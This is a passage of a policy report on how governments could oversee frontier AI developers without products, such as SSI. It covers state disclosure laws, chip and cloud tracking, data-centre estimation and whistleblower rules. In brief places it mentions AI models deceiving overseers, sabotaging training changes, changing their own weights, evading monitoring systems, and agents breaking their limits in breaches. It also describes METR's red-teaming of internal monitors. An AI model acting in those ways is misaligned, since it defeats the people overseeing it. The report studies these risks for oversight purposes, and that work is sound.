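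Congress has considered tests that combine revenue and research spending, and their reach depends heavily on whether a developer must meet both conditions or only one. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, required both revenue and high research spending, which excluded SSI. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. SSI could qualify through its spending once it trained a large enough model. This change could still be worthwhile even though it would mostly affect Anthropic's competitors, since Anthropic already has to follow the state laws.

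California's yearly review of SB 53 will soon raise the same question. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report by Ziosi and a dozen co-authors presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. This purpose is a strong argument for covering well-funded companies without revenue, because the state can learn a good deal about a public model without a special report but has no comparable way to learn about SSI's models.

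### The federal rule that never took effect

The United States briefly had a reporting duty that didn't depend on revenue. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares this term with the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The duty initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

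These companies had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and their safety test results. Anyone who acquired a very large cluster of computers also had to report its location and computing power, even if they had no model. The initial threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast connections between the machines.

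In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirement. Companies would have had to report every quarter on any covered training run or computing cluster, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's questions about safety and security. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies at first.

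President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by then and does not appear to have issued one since. A later Trump order set up a voluntary regime instead. Mondaq reports that this order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute brings a model under the regime.

The 2024 rule would have covered a company like SSI much better than the current state laws do. Whatever its revenue, SSI would have had to tell officials about its first very large training run up to six months in advance. DeepSeek's V3 would still have fallen below both thresholds. The rule was also never tested, so it is unclear whether the government could have made good use of the reports.

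### What a report should contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* gives the most detailed list of what developers should report. The list covers any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as writing training data, testing other models or doing AI research, even if the public can use the model too. The paper's 15 questions are shortened below. Asterisks mark the four it prioritizes, which it describes as very useful and relatively easy to answer.

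| Subject | Question | What the answer could show |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How are the internal models related to public ones? | What safety training they probably received |
| | How do they score on tests relevant to automated AI research? | A sudden jump in research ability |
| | What share of internal inference do they use? | How much the company relies on them |
| | How do their abilities differ from those of public models?* | A hidden lead, for example in hacking |
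| Usage | What tasks do they do? | Whether they help to build their successors |
| | How long do they work without human direction? | How far a mistake might spread |
| | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?* | Whether a faulty or sabotaged change could slip through |
| Safety | What safeguards are in place?* | Whether the company logs and monitors what the models do |
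| | How has the company tried to defeat its own safeguards? | Whether they work under attack |
| | How do the models score on tests of misalignment, and how easily can people monitor their reasoning? | Whether the models might deceive their overseers |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? | Whether it has considered dangers such as a model changing its own weights |
| | What rules and reporting channels do employees have? | Whether staff can raise an alarm |
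| | What worrying behaviour does it look for, and how would it respond?* | Whether it has a plan before something goes wrong |
| | How often does it review these practices? | Whether its rules keep pace with its models |
| | Who has access? | How few people control a powerful system |

Two of the questions compare a company's internal models with its own public ones, so they need changing for a company like SSI. SSI could instead compare its model with the best public models from other companies. The list also has no separate question about incidents or the security of the weights, although the paper mentions both. After the breaches at Hugging Face and Medicare, companies should report whether any agent has broken its limits and who was affected.

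A company with no product also needs a different timetable for disclosure. Many developers report internal use in a system card, which they normally publish with a release. The paper proposes a separate report every 90 days instead, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. It acknowledges that "significant change" needs a clearer definition and that frequent deadlines might encourage companies to rush.

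*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests a way to reduce this work. A developer would write a risk report whenever it begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In it, the developer would argue that the model is safe to use and give evidence for each combination of threat and risk factor. The risk report could usually focus on the most capable or dangerous internal model.

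The developer would update the report when something undermined its earlier argument for safety. The length of the update would depend on how much the capability or risk had grown, so a quarter with little change might need only a short confirmation. This would suit a small company, but it relies on the developer to notice and admit that its old argument no longer holds. The 15-question paper therefore adds that the report should include new privileged uses even if the developer thinks its earlier safety argument still covers them.

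### Publication, confidential reports and audits

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report safety information to government, other companies and civil society. These groups don't all need the same details. Publishing information lets the most people check a company's claims, and developers can safely publish much of their general approach to training a model to behave well. But a detailed description of a company's monitoring system could help an attacker, or even a misaligned model, evade it. News that a company had moved much of its compute to internal research could also lead rivals to do the same.

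A confidential report can contain more than a public one. The 15-question paper recommends publishing a high-level summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A company could tell a regulator at once that a new model came from an existing family, and publish that fact after a short delay. IAPS likewise proposes sending indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators.

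California already combines public safety frameworks with confidential summaries of internal risks, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Officials may pass critical incident reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). From 2027 the office must also publish an anonymised yearly report on incidents. Because so few companies are involved, readers may be able to guess which one an incident concerns, or the office may leave out so much that readers learn very little.

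Reports may be inaccurate, whether they are public or confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The bill's supporters dropped that requirement and raised the revenue threshold in response to opponents.

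An outside auditor can see confidential material and compare it with the company's claims. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that state officials in Illinois will receive the auditor's full report. An audit can also improve safety directly. The 15-question paper describes how David Rein of METR found several new weaknesses in some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems by attacking them for three weeks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

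Quarterly confidential reports and an occasional audit would be reasonable for a company like SSI. A short public statement could give the company's safety rules and confirm that it has filed its reports, without revealing how good its model is.

### Burden, trade secrets and competition

According to the 15-question paper, setting up a reporting system would cost the most, and later reports would be relatively cheap for developers that already write system cards and safety assessments. SSI has published neither, so it might have more to prepare. But two full-time employees at $350,000 each would cost $700,000 a year, or 0.5% of the cost of a $140 million training run. Difficult capability tests would add to that cost. A university group or a start-up with a few hundred chips might not be able to afford the reports, so a good trigger would exempt such groups.

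None of the 15 questions is directly about how the company trained its model, so SSI could keep its central idea secret. Some answers would still be commercially valuable, since the tasks given to internal models might reveal a new way of working. Officials could ask for ranges or percentages instead of exact amounts of compute, which would reduce the damage from a leak but not prevent one.

Disclosure laws can protect incumbents if every company pays the same fixed cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a high spending threshold partly because it would exempt start-ups and reduce the pressure towards a concentrated market. But the current state laws favour rich newcomers over companies with customers. Requiring SSI to disclose the same basic information as OpenAI would remove this advantage, which has little to do with safety.

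The danger to competition would be greater if established companies helped to run the system. Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body supervised by a government agency, whose rules would bind all frontier developers. It argues that designing the body's governance carefully could limit the industry's influence. Even so, a neolab would have good reason to object if OpenAI or Google employees could read its reports or decide which tests it had to pass. Confidential reports should go to officials or independent evaluators with no stake in a rival.

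### Whether governments can use the reports

The Cato Institute argues that government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries required by California's law could become a formality, because companies must file them even when nothing has changed. California had not yet released its official reporting system at the time of Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, and was giving companies contact details on a website.

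This objection is serious, because an unread report can be worse than none if people believe from it that someone is watching. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach sat in a public inbox until the next afternoon, even though it was a clear message about one incident. A 40-page assessment of an unfamiliar model would be much harder to act on.

If 15 companies reported every quarter, officials would receive 60 reports a year, which a small expert team could read properly, but 100 companies would send 400. This volume is another reason to ask most companies for a short notice and keep full reports for the few with very large or capable models. Delaney and colleagues' proposal would also let officials spend less time on quarters in which little had changed.

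California is gaining some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the November Carnegie report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. The same month, the state recommended new safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). If a secretive company reported a sudden jump in its model's hacking ability, officials would need staff who could understand the result, and the authority to ask for a second test before the company used the model more widely.

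## Finding large training projects through chips, cloud accounts and data centres

A disclosure law depends on companies reporting honestly, so officials need another way to find out who is training large models. The most promising approach is to track the hardware. A company can keep its ideas and code secret, but training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, which other firms must make, sell, house and power. Officials can use those firms' records to detect a large project, but the records are much less useful for identifying whose it is.

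### Why hardware is the easiest part to observe

A few factories make almost all of the world's most advanced AI chips. Barnett points out that they depend on equally few suppliers of fast memory and of the machines that print the circuits, and that most of the computing power sits in a fairly small number of large data centres. He thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls chips and data centres the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

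That footprint can be estimated from the chip count. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. NVIDIA rates its H100, a chip of roughly this speed, at 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip:

32,000 chips × 1.4 kW ≈ 45,000 kW, or 45 megawatts (MW)

This is roughly the average demand of 37,000 American homes. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would need a tenth as much.

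| Run or site | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (rough estimate for Grok 4) | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| One building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | Not used here | 147 MW |
| Systems that Thinking Machines plans to install | Not used here | At least 1,000 MW |

The figure for Abilene comes from *Methodology*, Epoch AI's explanation of how it studies data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a complete AI data centre typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt, so a 45 MW site would cost about $1.4 billion and a 4.5 MW site about $135 million.

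A 45 MW run is small by current standards. It would occupy less than a third of one building at Abilene, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The run might need only 22 MW, because most frontier developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Anyone who watched only the giant campuses would miss a run large enough to make its developer a frontier developer under the three state laws.

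### Sales and location records for chips

NVIDIA and its rivals know how many chips they sell and to whom, and server makers and distributors know where they ship them. A government could collect these records in a register. The United States recently created a small one through export controls from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if monthly reports name the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its performance and the quantity.

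If the same reports covered sales inside the United States, officials would learn of an order for 32,000 chips within weeks, well before the buyer could finish training a large model, but they would not learn what the chips were for. Sellers already need most of this information for invoices and export paperwork, so the extra cost should be modest. The register would also list many buyers who are no concern, such as a drug company running simulations.

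Sales records become less accurate when chips change hands. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of NVIDIA chips had secretly reached China in three months. It also quotes Erich Grunewald of the think tank IAPS, who says some smuggled shipments contain 10,000 chips. At the speeds assumed above, the chips in one such shipment could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month.

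Location checks would make the records more reliable. The method Grunewald describes uses a feature that modern AI chips already have:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip.
2. The chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity.
3. The server measures how long the answer took.

Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

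maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a signal after 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. A long delay is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a slow network could also cause it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require checks on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, in a version without compulsory tracking technology or remote off switches, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version would let companies choose between inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip. Signals are the hardest of the three to evade, and CSET found in September that they were also the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays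 reporting by MIT Technology Review.

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but the package had not yet passed. Even if it does, officials would learn nothing from the Act about chips that SSI used in California, because the Act is about smuggling to countries such as China.

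### Customer identification for cloud computing

A developer that rents its chips doesn't appear in the sales records, because the cloud provider is the buyer. But the provider has to know who is paying, how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require providers to check and report on customers who rent enough computing power to build frontier models.

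Under the proposed scheme, government and industry would together set a threshold and adjust it over time so that it covered frontier developers but not most others. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones. The government would need staff able to run and enforce the scheme. It would also have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules, since a developer can rent chips abroad.

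A few months later, the Commerce Department proposed its own customer checks, though it was mainly worried about foreign hackers who rented American servers. According to Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing Know Your Customer*, the January 2024 proposal would require cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It would also let the department restrict certain foreigners' access, and require providers to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that might help with cyberattacks.

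According to National Law Review, the checks would have collected customers' names, addresses, sources of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to access the account, along with details of anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer. Public comments closed in April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025, and it seems never to have been finalised.

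The export controls of November 2026 revived customer checks for a different reason. They require a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows it will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit equals the full power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is strict, since 750 H100s running at 40% of full speed would take nearly 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had nearly three times as many chips.

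The rule requires each firm in the chain to question the next one. A chip supplier must ask a foreign data centre who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers from outside China who train models for a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

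Lin Junyang's Shanghai start-up, 语用科技, couldn't easily rent a large cluster of American chips in Malaysia without US officials finding out. If it rented them in China, the officials would depend on Chinese firms to find out. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes a January rule that requires Chinese buyers of certain American chips to vet their own remote users.

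Customer checks take up suppliers' and providers' time and can delay ordinary business. A Chinese retailer that wanted a large cluster to forecast its inventory would need a licensed data centre, although the rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content. The rule also may not survive a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided as a service, and it had supported a bill to expand its authority.

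The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule both apply to customers based on nationality, so neither covers an American company with $8 billion, no product and a rented cluster.

### Registration of data centres

A government could instead ask the owners of data centres to register. The most useful register would list each centre's address, power capacity, types and numbers of AI chips, and the name of any tenant who used more than a set share of those chips. Malaysia is taking a step in this direction. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

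The revoked US executive order of 2023 required reports on clusters starting at the equivalent of 100,000 of the chips assumed here, or about 140 MW. But a cluster a third of that size could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. To include such clusters, a register would have to start at about 20 or 30 MW.

At that level it would include many ordinary cloud data centres, some scientific supercomputers and possibly cryptocurrency mines. The burden on their owners would be small if they only had to fill in a short form once a year, and they already give much of the same information to local governments and power companies. Owners who made a false entry would risk being caught, since officials could compare the declared power with the electricity supplied. Tenants' names would be harder to verify from outside, so inspectors would need the right to see contracts.

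### Satellite images, permits and power records

Outsiders can study a data centre without anyone's permission. Epoch AI does this systematically, and publishes its results:

1. It finds sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases.
2. It looks in satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.
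3. It measures the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.
4. It converts the cooling capacity into power for computing equipment, and the power into a number of chips.
5. It checks the results against permits, company statements and any other sources.

The two main formulas are:

computing power in MW = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

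number of chips = computing power in MW ÷ power per chip, including its share of other equipment

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. From these details, its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Permits are valuable because they describe a data centre before it is built. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators. Applications may also include blueprints and the owner's name. But not every local government publishes these documents, and companies change their plans.

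The estimates are good enough to identify a large project but too rough to enforce a legal threshold. Epoch AI expects its figure for computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. If it estimated a site's total power at 45 MW, the real figure would probably be between 32 and 63 MW, and a 90-day run there could use between 7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger errors happen when the analysts misidentify equipment. Their first calculation for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin gave an implausible 1.5 GW because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

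Other analysts don't always agree with Epoch AI. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected an Amazon campus in Indiana to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model to businesses and doesn't publish it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that even Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder to repeat.

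The coverage of Epoch AI's database is a bigger problem than its accuracy. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States. Epoch AI says it may miss data centres below 100 MW, so it could miss one the size of the 45 MW cluster.

Satellites are most useful where other records are missing. American sales records would not show a data centre full of Chinese chips, but Epoch AI was able to use satellite images to study Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It estimated that the site had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, then the world's largest AI data centre. This work also costs little compared with the data centres it measures, and it rarely leads to false accusations, because analysts can study a building's roof without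 making claims about the people inside.

### Whose cluster it is

Overhead images can't show who is using the chips either. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal its users, because contracts between AI companies and cloud providers are often secret. A provider could stop renting a hall to OpenAI and rent it to SSI without any visible change outside the building.

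If SSI's planned expansion gave it 20,000 chips, they would draw about 28 MW, a fifth of the power capacity of one building at Abilene. With 100,000 chips, it would need about 140 MW, nearly the building's full capacity. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems do more computation per watt, so SSI could get the same performance from a smaller cluster. It is not publicly known where SSI will put the systems or whether it will own them.

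The table compares two ways SSI could expand in the United States with a Chinese company renting abroad.

| Source of evidence | SSI rents 20,000 chips | SSI builds its own data centre for 20,000 chips | 语用科技 rents 20,000 American chips in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller's records | Name the cloud provider as the buyer | Name SSI as the buyer | Name the data centre or its supplier as the buyer |
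| Cloud provider's records | Name SSI and show how many chips it uses | None | Name the company and show how many chips it uses |
| Permits and satellite images | Show the provider's building | Show the building and perhaps SSI's name | Show the building |
| Customer checks under US rules | None, because SSI is American | None | The supplier or data centre needs a licence |

In the first case, the cloud provider knows far more than satellite images could show. NVIDIA probably knows a lot too, as SSI's investor and supplier. NVIDIA has started to use this kind of position for export control. In November it told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. It has since said it will require specialised cloud companies outside the United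 States to install its chip-monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which can show where the chips are for government audits.

Governments shouldn't rely on suppliers to do this voluntarily. NVIDIA earns money from every sale, and one of its customers, the Singaporean company Megaspeed, is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it follows export law and will cooperate with the authorities.

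A simple improvement would be to extend customer identification to very large domestic customers. For example, providers could have to report anyone who rented more than 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, such a customer would be spending more than $175 million a year, so universities and ordinary start-ups would be exempt. The rule would cover SSI in both examples above. A cluster of 10,000 chips would take more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would give officials time to ask what it was for. Some of the reported customers would only be running chatbots or recommending films, and they could explain this in a short statement.

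The rule would fail if SSI owned its chips. Officials would then need the seller's records or a data centre register, which is a good reason to combine these methods.

### How far monitoring by compute can reach

As algorithms improve, training a model of a given capability takes less hardware, which makes it harder to detect. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain, a model that now needs a 45 MW cluster would need 4.5 MW next year. The lowest prominent estimate of the gain implies 15 MW, and the highest implies less than 1 MW. Monitoring therefore works best for the newest and largest models, and officials should expect to lose the ability to detect training at any given level of capability within a few years. Barnett thinks monitoring by compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

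Early research already uses too few chips to find. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had required less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s would draw about 11 kilowatts, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But a company that wants to reach the frontier still has to test its best ideas on a lot of chips.

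Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, which makes each one less conspicuous. Barnett sees this mainly as a future danger, if the techniques become good enough to train a highly dangerous model on many small clusters. The November export rule already counts linked data centres as one if they share work or resources. Splitting a run between sites doesn't reduce the number of chips someone has to buy or rent, so sales and cloud records are less affected than satellite images.

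Overseeing training also addresses only part of the risk, because a finished model can run on a few chips. Barnett thinks containing a dangerous model that already existed would require monitoring even small clusters, which might be too difficult. A company that used thousands of copies to automate its research would be easier to notice, because it would need a large cluster to run them and their experiments.

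### Privacy and trade

The strongest privacy objection is that customer checks collect personal data about many people to find very few suspects. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the 2024 proposal could divert resources from work that actually identified cyberattacks. Its example was Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts and stayed undetected for a long time. A check on names and addresses might not have stopped them.

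ITIF's argument is good against checking every foreigner who rents a server, but much weaker against a rule for customers who spend $175 million a year. Such a customer can't easily pass for an ordinary account holder, and the provider will already have negotiated a contract with it and checked that it can pay. Officials would need the company's name, its owners and the number of chips, but not its data, its code or the internet addresses of its staff.

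Cloud companies also worry about having to judge what their customers are doing. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the trade group i2Coalition, asked the Commerce Department to let providers rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. This would cost little and keep providers out of their customers' files. But it would depend on developers being honest, so providers should at least report the number of chips from their own records.

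The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, told Congress in March 2026 that the Chip Security Act's requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing and NVIDIA has not confirmed it. NVIDIA later decided to require location software from some foreign customers, which makes the claim that tracking is unworkable hard to accept.

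A more serious trade objection is that foreign customers may buy Chinese chips if American ones come with too many conditions. The Trump administration has been sensitive to this. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The version of the Chip Security Act that passed the House committee also let the commerce secretary waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness.

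A reporting requirement is much less restrictive than a licence requirement, because the sale can go ahead while officials read the report. Requiring reports on chips rented inside the United States would also give foreign buyers no new reason to switch suppliers. American cloud providers could lose some business if large customers moved abroad to avoid the reports, which is why Egan and Heim want other countries to adopt the same rules.

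## Finding concealed projects through people, records and intelligence

The owner of a concealed project won't file a disclosure report, and may keep its chips out of the sales, cloud and data centre records that officials normally check. But the project still needs staff and money. Defectors exposed much of what inspectors and satellites had missed in the secret weapons programmes of Iraq and the Soviet Union, and people would probably be the best source on a hidden AI project too.

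### How Scher chose his 28 methods

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden AI research. The paper assumes that countries have agreed to stop developing superintelligence and want to know whether others are complying. No such agreement exists, so a hidden project today might be legal. Many of the methods could also be used to check compliance with narrower rules.

Scher drew up a longer list of methods from precedents, related fields and knowledge of how AI research works, then dropped the least promising. He grouped the rest by target and ranked each group informally by benefits and drawbacks. The drawbacks include loss of privacy, unfinished technical work and difficulty of use. The main benefit is how well a method works against governments with secret data centres, established AI companies, and academics or other researchers with few resources. Scher gives no scores,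 so another expert could reasonably rank the methods differently.

Eight of the methods are meant for covert projects. Another 12 monitor organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors. Of these, AI-assisted code review ranks first and resident auditors second. Five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher acknowledges that five of the 28, including public statements by world leaders, are not verification in the usual sense.

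Most of the methods outside the first group work only when the company or chip is already known. But one of them, reviewing the code for large training runs on monitored clusters, could still help expose a hidden project. A covert group might develop a new technique on a few hidden chips and then need a much bigger computer to use it. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar technique in the code would have reason to ask where it came from.

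### The leading methods against covert projects

Whistleblowers rank first among the sources for finding concealed projects. Scher recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, and strong rewards. A government could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter most if the project belonged to a hostile state.

The second method is ordinary intelligence work against organisations already known to have the necessary skills. Agencies could intercept communications, recruit informants and look for payments for chips or staff. Searching for unknown projects ranks third and is harder, because analysts would first have to work out who could run one. Some of the evidence might be public, because people who oppose a ban on principle may publish their results anyway. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already reads scientific literature to look for undeclared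 nuclear work.

Interviews and search warrants come fourth and fifth. A warrant could let inspectors examine buildings, files and computers, where they might find the notes that researchers usually keep of their ideas and experiments. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice anywhere in a member state, with no right of refusal, but no country has used this power, so it may do little to deter a government.

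The lowest-ranked methods are statements by leaders, lie detection and sting operations. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher thinks a weak signal could still justify further investigation. Such a signal could also put an innocent researcher under suspicion.

Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods to repress opponents, suppress legitimate research or carry out excessive surveillance. Information that inspectors collect could also leak. Whistleblowing carries much less risk of this kind because it doesn't require the state to watch anyone. That is a good reason to start with it while AI research is still legal.

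Scher guesses that if governments banned frontier research, the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative, and it depends on whether people expect the ban to be enforced. He also thinks it is reasonable to estimate that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers. If there were 20,000, the remaining effort would equal the work of 200 to 2,000 people. That is far more than SSI's reported staff of about 50, though it would probably be split among many small groups.

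### Whom the state laws protect

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees" of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. Section 1107 of the California Labor Code defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects only reports of legal violations.

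It is unclear how many people SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could include anyone who works on information security, or only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that qualified as frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, so staff elsewhere may not have had the protection.

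The distinction matters a lot at a company like SSI, because without large revenue it would have few SB 53 duties to violate. To qualify for whistleblower protection, an engineer there who thought a secret model was dangerous would need a safety role or evidence that the company had broken some other law.

SB 53 also leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, although AI companies often hire contractors to test their models. LawAI thinks a contractor who worked full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. The law does not explicitly protect people who go to the press or the public, even in an emergency. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, but the employee can also sue for damages. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility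 and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

In May 2025, Whistleblower Network News reported that New York's RAISE bill had its own protections against retaliation. The final act has none, unlike California's law (Davis Polk, 2026). But New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers former employees and independent contractors, and applies to any employer with at least one employee (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). According to JD Supra, it protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to the public.

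In SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly copied California's definition of a covered employee. It also amended the state's general whistleblower law, which already protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to mention the new act. The act's whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027. National Law Review lists them as starting in 2028, but the act's text sets no such delay.

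SB 315 may have a drafting mistake that affects whistleblowers. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the rules on these reports are in Section 20. Section 30 only explains how the act relates to other laws. Illinois should correct the reference before anyone has to rely on the exemption.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a breach of the law | Any employee | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Any employee |
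| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees of a frontier developer, for catastrophic risks only | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Any employee |
| Must the company have an anonymous internal channel? | Only a large frontier developer | The RAISE Act doesn't require one | Only a large frontier developer |
| State fine for retaliation | Up to $10,000 | None in the RAISE Act | None in SB 315 |

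### The federal bill and the European channel

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers or security weaknesses, even if no one has broken the law. Employers could not use a contract to take these rights away. The bill does not appear to have become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

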